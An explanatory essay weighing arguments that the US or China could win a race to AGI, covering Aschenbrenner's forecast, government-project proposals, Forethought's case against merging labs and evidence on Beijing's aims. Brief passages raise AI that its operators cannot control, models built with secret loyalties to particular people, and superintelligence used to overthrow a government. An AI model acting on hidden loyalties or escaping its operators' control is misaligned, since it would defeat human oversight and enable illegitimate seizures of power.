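# Could one state win the race to AGI? The arguments and the evidence about who builds advanced AI

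## What the claim says and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and some writers predict that one government, or a developer tied to one, will succeed first and gain lasting power over its rivals. The idea has reached official policy. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, referring to the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. In 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan.

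According to Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong about work done at the research group Convergence Analysis, the argument in its present form became prominent in 2024, mostly because of two essays. One is *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The other is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that whoever leads on the most advanced AI will have a decisive military advantage.

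### Terms and developers

Writers set the bar for AGI at different heights, and a lower bar makes an early winner more likely but the prize smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", and proposes a score from 0 to 100 per cent based on the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets a much higher bar. It defines AGI as a system that is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most such definitions, arguing in part that human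 cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Much of the writing on the race to AGI is about superintelligence, which would come later. AGI would lead to it through an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress that would begin once AI systems did AI research themselves.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. It needs compute, the chips and computing capacity used to train and run models. Training produces a large set of numbers called the model's weights. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download and run it. The capability lag is the time a follower takes to match what the leader could already do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research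 Priorities* (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Chinese developers that are often mentioned include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. All of these are companies, so anyone who predicts that a state will win has to explain what role the state would play.

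### What counts as winning

"Winning" can mean reaching AGI first, but that doesn't determine what happens afterward. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an essay on what the US government should do, treats the race for AGI as one of five races with China and allows that reaching it first may not be decisive.

Winning can also mean keeping a lead. The White House plan leans toward this meaning, predicting that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary first-mover gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. Even a very long lead need not bring control over the rest of the world. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point to stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique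 for making advanced chips, as fields where the leader has stayed ahead for decades. Neither lead has given its holder that control.

The most demanding meaning is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), defining it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Advocates of racing seldom use the phrase. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage", which Mateusz takes to mean the same thing. An advantage can also be large without being decisive. For instance, a state might be sure of winning a war but only with sizable losses, or it might bargain from strength and still have to compromise.

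Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the contest is a race only in this last sense, because a race needs a goal state, which is missing from ordinary economic rivalry such as competition over GDP. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, make a similar point against the whole idea of an AI race. They argue that, short of permanently disabling a competitor, AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. One can also accept that AI will be powerful but doubt that building it first would bring a lasting advantage. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thinks that if American laboratories achieve superintelligence, Chinese ones are well placed to follow closely, and compares this to the United States losing its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

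### Could win, should win, would win

Much of the literature that sounds like prediction is advice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys what experts expect from advanced AI, and uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever first has it will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The survey found that those who hope for a victory by the United States and its allies generally do not predict one with confidence. They regard China as a serious contender and present their proposals as steps a country must take to raise its chances. Aschenbrenner, for example, writes that China "can be competitive" and that the United States "must win", but neither phrase predicts that a particular state will win. The scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, does make a prediction. It predicts a race between the two countries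 without recommending one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the case for it as a prisoner's dilemma. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, because 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, even though both would do better if both held back. Anyone who accepts these payoffs should expect both states to race. But the payoffs are the same for both states, so this argument for racing doesn't predict which one will reach AGI first.

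### How a developer can belong to a state

A state-linked developer is one that a government runs, partly owns, funds, directs or can command. These relationships involve very different degrees of control, so a claim such as "China will win" is vague unless the writer specifies which one applies.

The strongest version is a government laboratory, where the state employs the researchers and sets their goals. The programme that the Review Commission asked Congress to establish and fund could take this form. It would count as a centralised project if it also absorbed or replaced the competing companies.

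Part-ownership is a looser tie between a state and a company. The US government took a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving it a 5 per cent stake (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). A state can also pay for a developer's inputs, as India does through the IndiaAI Mission, which supports domestic AI companies with public money and access to compute.

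A government can have legal command over a company without owning any of its shares. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* describes how Anthropic blocked access to two of its models on the Trump administration's orders. Such an order can stop a release, but it does not by itself let officials choose what the company's researchers work on.

An ordinary supplier contract is a weak tie between a state and an AI company. For example, a defence ministry might buy access to a commercial model for its staff on the terms open to any large customer. Even this tie can become stronger. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists dependence on government procurement as one way nationalisation begins, along with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes. When such pressure grows without a transfer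 of ownership, it is usually called soft nationalisation.

### The six premises

The full claim, that one state will reach AGI first and dominate the others, needs six things to be true.

1. **AGI is attainable soon.** If it lies many decades away, today's ranking of countries and companies is a poor guide to who will be in front when it comes.

2. **AGI gives great power to whoever holds it.** Amadori and colleagues trace the expected route. AI systems take over AI research, so that a small lead grows by itself. The same systems then design weapons, run cyber operations and multiply industrial output, until the leader can disarm its opponents at little cost. The word "holds" carries an assumption of its own, namely that the operators can keep such a system under control. People who doubt this expect humanity to lose, whichever flag the developer flew.

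3. **A state will control the project that gets there.** Control could come early, through a national laboratory, or late, if a government stepped in just as a private company was about to succeed. In the second case the state would have won without building anything.

4. **That state will arrive first.** It has to beat other states, and also any company outside its control, including companies on its own soil.

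5. **Its lead will last long enough to use.** How long is enough depends on the speed of progress. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years on superintelligence with the technological edge of the American-led coalition over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the ground fighting lasted 100 hours. If an intelligence explosion is under way, he thinks a lead of months could be decisive.

6. **It will use the lead to dominate.** A government with the means to subdue its rivals might offer them terms instead, or hesitate until they caught up. It might also fail to keep order at home, a possibility that Amadori and colleagues raise about the winner of any such race.

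To argue that a state *could* win, a writer has to show only that all six premises might hold together. A forecast that a state *would* win requires an estimate of the probability that they all do. If a reader gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of all six is about 26 per cent. The reader can therefore find every premise likely and still think the conclusion less likely than not. At 90 per cent each, the probability of all six is about 53 per cent. These percentages are illustrative and are not estimates about AI.

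### Which claims need which premises

Mateusz divides the American argument for racing into four theses that people usually treat as one. The theoretical thesis is that some possible AI technology would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage, however hard that technology might be to build. The practical thesis is that the United States can build it in present circumstances, soon enough to justify the investment. The thesis of beneficial US hegemony is a value judgement that, other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to get there first. The race thesis is a recommendation to try to build such AI because doing so is the country's best bet for making its values prevail, even if the attempt provokes a hostile reaction from rivals or allies.

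The last clause matters because an American project would change what other states do. In Mateusz's example, the Manhattan Project prompted the Soviet Union to build its own nuclear arsenal. A plan that looks worthwhile if other states do nothing may look worse once they respond. Someone could also accept all four theses and still expect China to reach AGI first, since none of them is a prediction that the United States will win.

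| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A state reaches AGI first | AGI is attainable soon, a state controls the project, and that state arrives first |
| A state gains a decisive strategic advantage | All of that, and also that AGI gives great enough power and the lead lasts |
| A state dominates its rivals | All six premises |
| Theoretical thesis (Mateusz) | Some form of AI gives great enough power, whoever builds it and whenever |
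| Practical thesis (Mateusz) | The United States is able to build such AI soon and turn it into a decisive advantage |
| Race thesis (Mateusz) | The practical thesis as background, and a judgement that racing beats the alternatives after rivals react |
| Companies stay in front | AGI may come soon and bring great power, but no state controls the project |
| No state wins outright | AGI may come soon, but its power is not decisive or the lead does not last |

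The American and Chinese versions of the full claim depend most on different assumptions. American companies lead now, so the American version depends heavily on the government gaining control of them and on their keeping that lead. For China, the harder step is overtaking the American companies and reaching AGI first. The argument that the Chinese state would have control is based on the Communist Party's power over Chinese firms.

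Aschenbrenner wants a victorious America to enforce safety norms and offer its adversaries a non-proliferation regime. He fears that a victorious China would use superintelligence for conquest, though he says he does not know its leaders' intentions. An American who argues for racing therefore needs to assume mainly that the other side would use a victory to dominate.

### Why the race is often assumed to be closed

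In a closed race, developers keep their models, methods and progress secret from rivals. Writers add this condition to support the premise that the lead lasts. If rivals can copy the leader's work, the lead lasts only as long as copying takes, so secrecy extends it by making them repeat the research themselves.

Arbel and Tokson list ways that know-how spreads. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, and DeepSeek built on them. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a competitor's model, a technique called distillation, and states can spy. Aschenbrenner worries most about spying. He expects American laboratories to be well ahead in algorithms by default, but thinks China will match them by theft unless they lock down their secrets very soon. His prediction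 therefore depends on laboratories keeping their secrets, as does any prediction that relies on a long lead in ideas rather than in chips or power stations.

Secrecy about methods may not be enough to meet the condition. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach succeeded at scale, and DeepSeek brought out a comparable model, R1, four months later. To prevent this, a developer would have to conceal the achievement itself, which is difficult for a company that depends on selling its best models.

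## The case for a government-led American project

Some American writers expect Washington to take charge of AGI, or want it to, partly because a government would not have to sell its best models and could keep them secret. Aschenbrenner makes the boldest case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He presents his main claim as a prediction that the government will step in, whether or not anyone thinks it should.

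### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner compares the state of AI policy in 2024 to February 2020, when few Americans took Covid seriously. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects the government's response to AI to follow the same pattern over several years. In his forecast, models would beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026 and bring the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. Officials would become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, perhaps because a model had helped a novice make a bioweapon or had hacked a critical system by itself, or because they had found Chinese spies in the laboratories. The government project would get under way between late 2026 and 2028, followed by an intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030.

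Aschenbrenner's "Project" need not involve nationalisation in the legal sense. He expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He has in mind a joint venture between the laboratories, the big cloud-computing companies and the government, which might deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could go back to civilian products, as Boeing did when it applied what it had learned from building bombers to the 707 airliner. He points out that even this would give private firms an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make components for nuclear weapons but the government never lets them possess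 a finished one.

Much of the chapter explains why start-ups could not do the job. Security alone would rule them out, in Aschenbrenner's view, because a spy who copied a model's weights would have the superintelligence itself. He thinks a private company probably could not protect the weights if China's Ministry of State Security made stealing them its first priority. Defending them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work inside a SCIF (a sealed facility for handling secret intelligence) and physical protection of the data centres. Only a government can provide some of these measures.

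He also argues that the head of a company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and would not need the staff's cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept the armed forces in check, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies, he writes, collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

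Commercial rivalry adds to the danger. A leading company might want to use some of its lead to improve safety, for instance by delaying a training run for three months, but it would risk falling behind unless its competitors did the same. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would handle such decisions well, but he thinks leaving them to start-ups is worse. He wants the project to include allies, on the model of the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work, and its non-proliferation regime to offer other countries a share of the benefits.

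He uses these reasons why the government *should* step in as evidence that it *will*. To get from one to the other, he assumes that officials will eventually see the danger as he does and respond on a matching scale. He expects their response to be late and clumsy, and he calls the project's competence perhaps the most important thing still undecided. So he is confident that there will be a project, but much less confident that it will be good enough to win.

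### What the Commission and the think tank proposed

Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024, and in November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI to Congress. The proposal is the first of ten key recommendations in the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners voted to approve. The Commission's definition of AGI is close to superintelligence because it covers systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

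Both of the specific measures are ways of buying from companies, although the name suggests a government laboratory. Congress would authorise and fund multi-year contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the federal rules for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation does not include merging the AI laboratories or ending competition between them. A year later the Commission's first priority was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

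In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, proposed a different design to the incoming Trump administration. Its six-page memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, calls for several "moonshot" programmes at the same time. It argues that AGI is not purely a hardware problem, so the country can make more than one attempt, and that varied attempts make success more likely. One programme would be a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, where permits come quickly. A general would lead it under the president's AI adviser, an arrangement borrowed from Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine programme. A steering committee of technologists would report directly to the president for six months to start the other programmes.

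The think tank also wanted the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals had weaponised. It took no side on nationalisation, and only asked the government to clarify its own role and the private sector's. Its parallel programmes are nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's merger, in which the West would put its best scientists and all the chips it could find into one effort.

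### What Gladstone AI learned from its interviews

Neither proposal dealt much with how such a project would survive a determined attack. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the company Gladstone AI, covers this in detail. It is based on twelve months of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at the leading laboratories.

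In November 2024 they toured a working AI data centre, which had cost about $2 billion, with some of the former operators. The operators soon found a way to disable a key component for $20,000 to $30,000. The site's head of security guessed that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. A simple addition to the site would block the cheapest versions of the attack, but nobody had thought of it. Supply chains worried them more, because nobody can fix them quickly. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts. One Taiwanese firm, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the small chips that supervise servers. These chips keep running when the server is off and would give an intruder privileged access to it.

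Harris and Harris conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory, and that the United States therefore has no real lead to lose. Chinese agencies can spy on American companies but American agencies may not, so a breakthrough at a private laboratory might reach the Chinese military before it reaches the Pentagon. The evidence is uneven. The data-centre visit is a concrete test by people who know how to carry out such attacks. The claim about penetration is a judgement based on a few public cases of espionage and mostly unnamed insiders, and heavy redactions make parts of the report impossible to check.

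Most of the energy, defence and security specialists Harris and Harris spoke to, including people inside government, doubted that the government could run the project from day to day. They said frontier AI moves too fast and needs quick, bold decisions about people and money. Harris and Harris think that if one department oversees the project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience of supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear non-proliferation. But they would limit its role to high-level supervision and oversight of security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Companies would do the research, and private investors would supply much of the money in return for profits from any models the project could safely sell.

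Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the United States could not hide such a project, because it would use too much electricity. Spreading it over several states would leave the links between sites too exposed. China would therefore know from the start, and would probably speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American effort. Harris and Harris infer that defence would not be enough, and that the project would need offensive operations against its rivals from the first day. They accept that this risks escalation, but argue that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke the same attacks and have less protection.

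Of these four, only Aschenbrenner predicts a national project. The Commission and the Special Competitive Studies Project advocate one, and would have little reason to if they thought it was coming anyway. Harris and Harris also write mainly as advocates, though much of what they recommend would be useful without a national project. If one does come, they expect the government to recognise the need for it suddenly. Some of their sources, including former officers of the National Security Agency, think that if nothing changes, the most likely outcome is that China steals an American company's model just before the company reaches superintelligence, and sabotages its data centres.

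### One project or several

A government that wanted control could still leave several laboratories competing under its supervision. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it calls a rough note, the research group Forethought compares that arrangement with merging the laboratories into one project. Forethought finds it very unclear which is better but leans against merging, and warns readers not to be very confident that centralising would be good.

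Merging Western developers into one project would reduce the rivalry between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can also race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has some benefits, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to judge. Pooling Western chips should speed up the Americans, and a longer lead would let them slow down later, when AI was passing human level and safety work mattered most. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might be less inventive. China might centralise as well, or try to hold the Americans back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. And politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it hard to pause even with a comfortable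 lead.

Forethought is much less sure than Aschenbrenner that merging the projects would improve security. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the intelligence agencies. It would also be a more valuable target, so the attacks might be more serious and start sooner. A very large project would give spies more people and buildings to target. The government could also provide strong protection to several separate companies, or require it of them. Forethought suspects merging would do more to protect the model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have even more reason to try.

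Its tentative verdict rests on concentration of power. Rival developers have the expertise to spot each other's misconduct and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up with one another, which gives the rest of society access to those systems. A single project would face neither pressure and would probably become closely entangled with the government. A small group could then keep the most advanced systems for itself, or build secret loyalties to particular people into them. Congress could try to prevent this, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But a project with enormous power might ignore Congress's rules, whereas a company has to respond to competition to survive.

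Aschenbrenner and Forethought both worry about a coup but reach opposite conclusions, mainly because Aschenbrenner compares the government project with one chief executive in sole command of superintelligence, while Forethought compares it with several regulated companies that check each other. Forethought's comparison works only if no company pulls far ahead, because the others could do little to restrain a company that gained a large lead in an intelligence explosion. Forethought thinks the government could prevent such a lead by requiring the leading company to offer cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. But officials would have to understand the laboratories well and act before the explosion began, and Aschenbrenner's project would require much the same of them.

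### Conditions for a merged project

Forethought expects how good the chosen arrangement is to matter more than which one is chosen. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to describe what a good version of the merged project might look like. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a merger is likely or wise.

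She does suggest that it could happen through the Defense Production Act, under which the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government directed the available computing power to its own project, it might in effect ban frontier training everywhere else without owning any companies. She notes that people dispute whether the law would allow this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

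Several of her seven proposals would make it easier to stop development. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, and keeping it halted would require increasingly senior approval. The president could also order a halt. A civilian board of technical experts, with binding powers from Congress, would vote before training began, after its main stage, before staff used the model internally, and before the model gained access to new systems or data. To proceed, the developers would need a supermajority and a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe enough.

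The remaining features support the board and the halts:

- protected channels through which staff could report dangerous capabilities or object to a decision
- an internal audit team, and a separate group to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage
- a division to follow foreign projects and plan for crises such as theft of the weights
- limits on how far AI systems could take over the research
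- a programme, perhaps at one of the Energy Department's laboratories, to develop ways of checking that countries were keeping to an agreement to restrict AI

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, which would conflict with the goal most of its advocates have for it, reaching AGI before China. She argues that a single project could at least set one standard without a less careful American company undercutting it. A foreign project could still undercut it. Her conditions also do little to address Forethought's main worry, the concentration of power. She puts that outside the scope of her report, and the board she proposes would judge technical safety but have no say over how the government used the finished system.

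### Does military importance imply a takeover?

The main objection to Aschenbrenner's forecast is that the state would not necessarily run the laboratories even if he were right about almost everything to do with the technology. Investment could grow a hundredfold, and AGI could arrive and become essential to every serious military, without the government taking over its development. Tanks, missiles and the factories that make them all depend on electricity, but its early development was mostly private and the government is largely a customer. Much the same is true of steel and computing. Governments usually protect their military advantage at the last few steps of production. A country with plenty of electricity and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the state controls so much of the chain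 that produces them.

On this view, the need for a government project depends heavily on how much work it takes to put a trained model to military use. If the armed forces have to add their own data, tools and procedures, they can keep those secret and buy the model from a company that sells to everyone. Aschenbrenner supports his critics' argument elsewhere in *Situational Awareness* when he describes the models of 2024 as "hobbled", meaning that much of their ability goes unused until developers give them tools and background knowledge.

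Forethought also denies that a merger is inevitable. It argues that rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Officials will very likely want to be heavily involved for national security reasons, but Forethought thinks defence contracts or partnerships could give them that involvement without a single project.

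Part of this disagreement is about words. Forethought treats defence contracting as an alternative to centralisation, while Aschenbrenner would count a close enough contracting relationship as The Project. If contracts are enough to fulfil his forecast, it is much more likely to come true, but it then has little bearing on whether a state will win, because a government can buy from a company without controlling it. The forecast would support the claim that a state will win only if the laboratories merged, or at least answered to one government chain of command.

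Aschenbrenner's chapter could support a reply to the comparison with electricity. Electricity cannot design a bomber, but an AI system that could do any expert's work could carry out the remaining steps to a weapon by itself. A thief who stole its weights would also get the engineering ability, so guarding the final stages of production would protect very little. An electricity company also cannot use its product to overthrow the government. If Aschenbrenner is right that the head of an AI company might be able to, the state would have a reason to take control even without foreign rivals.

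This reply is convincing for superintelligence but weak for models that still need a lot of human work before they are useful to an army. It suggests that any government takeover will come late, when a company is close to superintelligence or already has it. By then much of the benefit may be gone. Aschenbrenner himself warns that if the government steps in only at the very end, others will already have the secrets and the weights. Harris and Harris add that existing data centres cannot be made secure enough after they are built and that new ones take time to build, so a government that waited until it was certain would have nowhere safe to put the project.

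## The case that China's party-state would win

The best-known argument for a Chinese victory also starts with a government that is slow to recognize the importance of AGI. Aschenbrenner makes it in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that urges the United States to win. He describes what China could do once its leaders decided to compete, but leaves open when that will happen. Some analysts think the leaders have already decided. Specialists more commonly think that Beijing wants something other than AGI from AI, at least for now.

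### A late start, then construction and theft

In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged the best Chinese models equal to those of America's second-tier laboratories, and thought many of them copied American designs. He called this a prelude, and expected that as AI companies' revenues and valuations soared, the Chinese Communist Party would realise what falling behind would mean for its power. He cited Google as a precedent for catching up, since it looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

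China would then need compute and algorithms. Aschenbrenner argues that electricity and construction will limit the largest training clusters more than chips will. He foresees a single cluster costing a trillion dollars and drawing 100 gigawatts. In the decade before he wrote, China added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity barely grew. Chinese chips were worse value than Nvidia's, but he thought China could probably compensate by spending more.

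China would get the algorithms by stealing them. Aschenbrenner credits algorithms with at least half of all progress in AI, and thinks the American lead in them could soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. The most valuable thing to steal would be a finished model that could do AI research by itself, because China could use the copy to start its own intelligence explosion. If China took less care over safety than the Americans, it might also finish sooner.

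Theft alone can only bring a follower level with the leader. To get ahead, China would have to run what it stole on more compute or with fewer delays, so the argument depends on construction and theft succeeding at about the same time. Aschenbrenner accepts that the Chinese government might be incompetent, or might stifle AI with regulation because it saw AI as a threat to the Party. He "wouldn't count on it", and advises Americans to assume that China will make an all-out effort. This is a reason to prepare for a Chinese project, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

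### Jamestown's case that Beijing has already decided

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an article from October 2025, argues that Beijing has already decided to pursue AGI. The foundation is an American research organisation that follows official Chinese writing closely. The article starts with the 2017 AI plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, which listed mathematical models for general AI among its research aims. In 2018 President Xi Jinping led a session on AI of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, and urged scientists to explore new territory, though the article concedes that he did not use the term AGI. He led another session in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, and told the Politburo that China must seize the opportunity and "win the advantage".

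In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan to use AI in science, industry, consumption, public administration and international cooperation, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Beijing intends to carry it out through what the Party calls the "new national system", which directs state bodies, elite laboratories and companies to work together on the same technology. The state builds computing centres, pays for research programmes and competitions, and sets standards for testing and safety. It expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn the results into products on a large scale.

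Jamestown mainly argues that adoption and frontier research support each other. Adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology. An official who talks about using AI in factories and phones may therefore also want AGI. If this is right, China has a unified national effort that combines public planning with private engineering, and its leaders can be in the race without a secret laboratory.

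The argument is weakest on the wording of the AI+ plan, because none of the phrases that Jamestown quotes from it contains the Chinese term for AGI. They concern software agents, large models for science and an "intelligent economy", and Jamestown concludes from them that the cabinet has in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on LessWrong, describes the plan as industrial policy that puts adoption first, with targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet those targets with models well short of AGI, and if a focus on adoption is evidence that Beijing wants AGI, almost any AI policy could be read the same way.

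### The state institutes' other route

The institutes that Chinese governments founded explicitly to work on AGI are firmer evidence for Jamestown's case. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe what two groups of these institutes are doing in Wuhan. They think the institutes might reach AGI by a route that American companies mostly ignore.

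The American companies train large models mainly on a fixed stock of data. The Wuhan groups favour "embodiment", in which an AI system learns by acting in a real environment or a close simulation of one. If AGI needs that kind of learning, a lead in chips and language models would matter much less than it seems.

One group began in May 2021, when the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry. Its main model, Zidong Taichu, works with several kinds of data and has a claimed 100 billion parameters. The computing centre that hosts it reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024. The developers want the model to keep evolving as it works on these users' problems.

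The other group is an institute that Peking University set up in Wuhan in November 2022. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles, also directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is backed by the city government and the science ministry. His team in Wuhan is building a "large-scale social simulator", which combines data about individuals, groups and public services into a virtual society of millions of people. Officials can use it to test policies and look for early signs of trouble. The designers also give the AI values meant to motivate it to explore and to keep what it learns acceptable to the Party.

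Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the system to other cities if it shows promise in Wuhan. They add that China's main science-funding body supports several unconventional approaches in its 2025 guide to AGI projects, and that Chinese researchers have linked neuroscience to AI since 2014. A state can pay for such research for years without a product to sell, which gives China some insurance if the American method stalls.

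The institutes' own websites and announcements are good evidence of what they want to build, but not that it works. The CSET analysts offer no independent test of whether the simulator has made any system more general. The simulator could be a capable tool for monitoring a city without leading to anything close to AGI. The analysts also give little support for their statement that the national government shares the goal, citing DeepSeek's company profile and one of their own earlier reports. The Chinese models that come closest to American ones are large language models from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

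### Is Beijing racing to AGI at all?

In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China's decision-makers expected AGI within years and were investing accordingly. It defined AGI as AI that surpasses people in essentially every kind of thinking.

The believer's strongest evidence on funding was that the Bank of China had just promised a trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years, at an event attended by the major economic ministries. The sceptic answered that this came to $28 billion a year, against a planned $100 billion a year for Stargate, an American data-centre project. The sceptic added that the bank's money would also go to robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and drones, and that state banks are reluctant to fund risky research.

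The believer blamed American export controls for China's lack of 100,000-chip clusters. The sceptic pointed to an estimate that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters. The chips were scattered across small, often underused data centres, and the sceptic thought nobody had gathered them because nobody with enough money believed that AGI was near.

The two also disagreed about DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi and Premier Li Qiang in the weeks after R1 made the company famous. But in his next annual work report, the premier promised wider use of large models and "AI-enabled phones and computers", and announced no push for AGI. The sceptic added that Baidu had to wait months for a licence before it could open its chatbot to the public in 2023, a delay that a government racing to build AGI would have avoided.

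ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, but warned that the debate reflected only the situation at the time. It would change its view if the government or major investors began to concentrate resources and talk differently in public.

A year later the sceptic's position still had expert support. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal. He described other races that matter more to them, in which Chinese companies try to get more out of limited compute, give models away so that developers everywhere adopt them, and build AI into cars, drones and robots. The spending gap also remained, with Alibaba planning to invest about $53 billion over three years and four American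 companies planning $650 billion for 2026 alone. In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* had drawn a similar contrast between China's long-term development goals and Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

Chan does compare one Chinese programme to the Manhattan Project, but it is in semiconductors. Beijing wants a chip supply chain that foreign governments cannot cut off. So the state can mobilise on the scale that Aschenbrenner fears, and its leaders have chosen to do so for chips. Someone who expects a Chinese AGI project could reply that it would need chips first. The evidence fits that reading too, although a country under export controls has plenty of other reasons to want its own chips.

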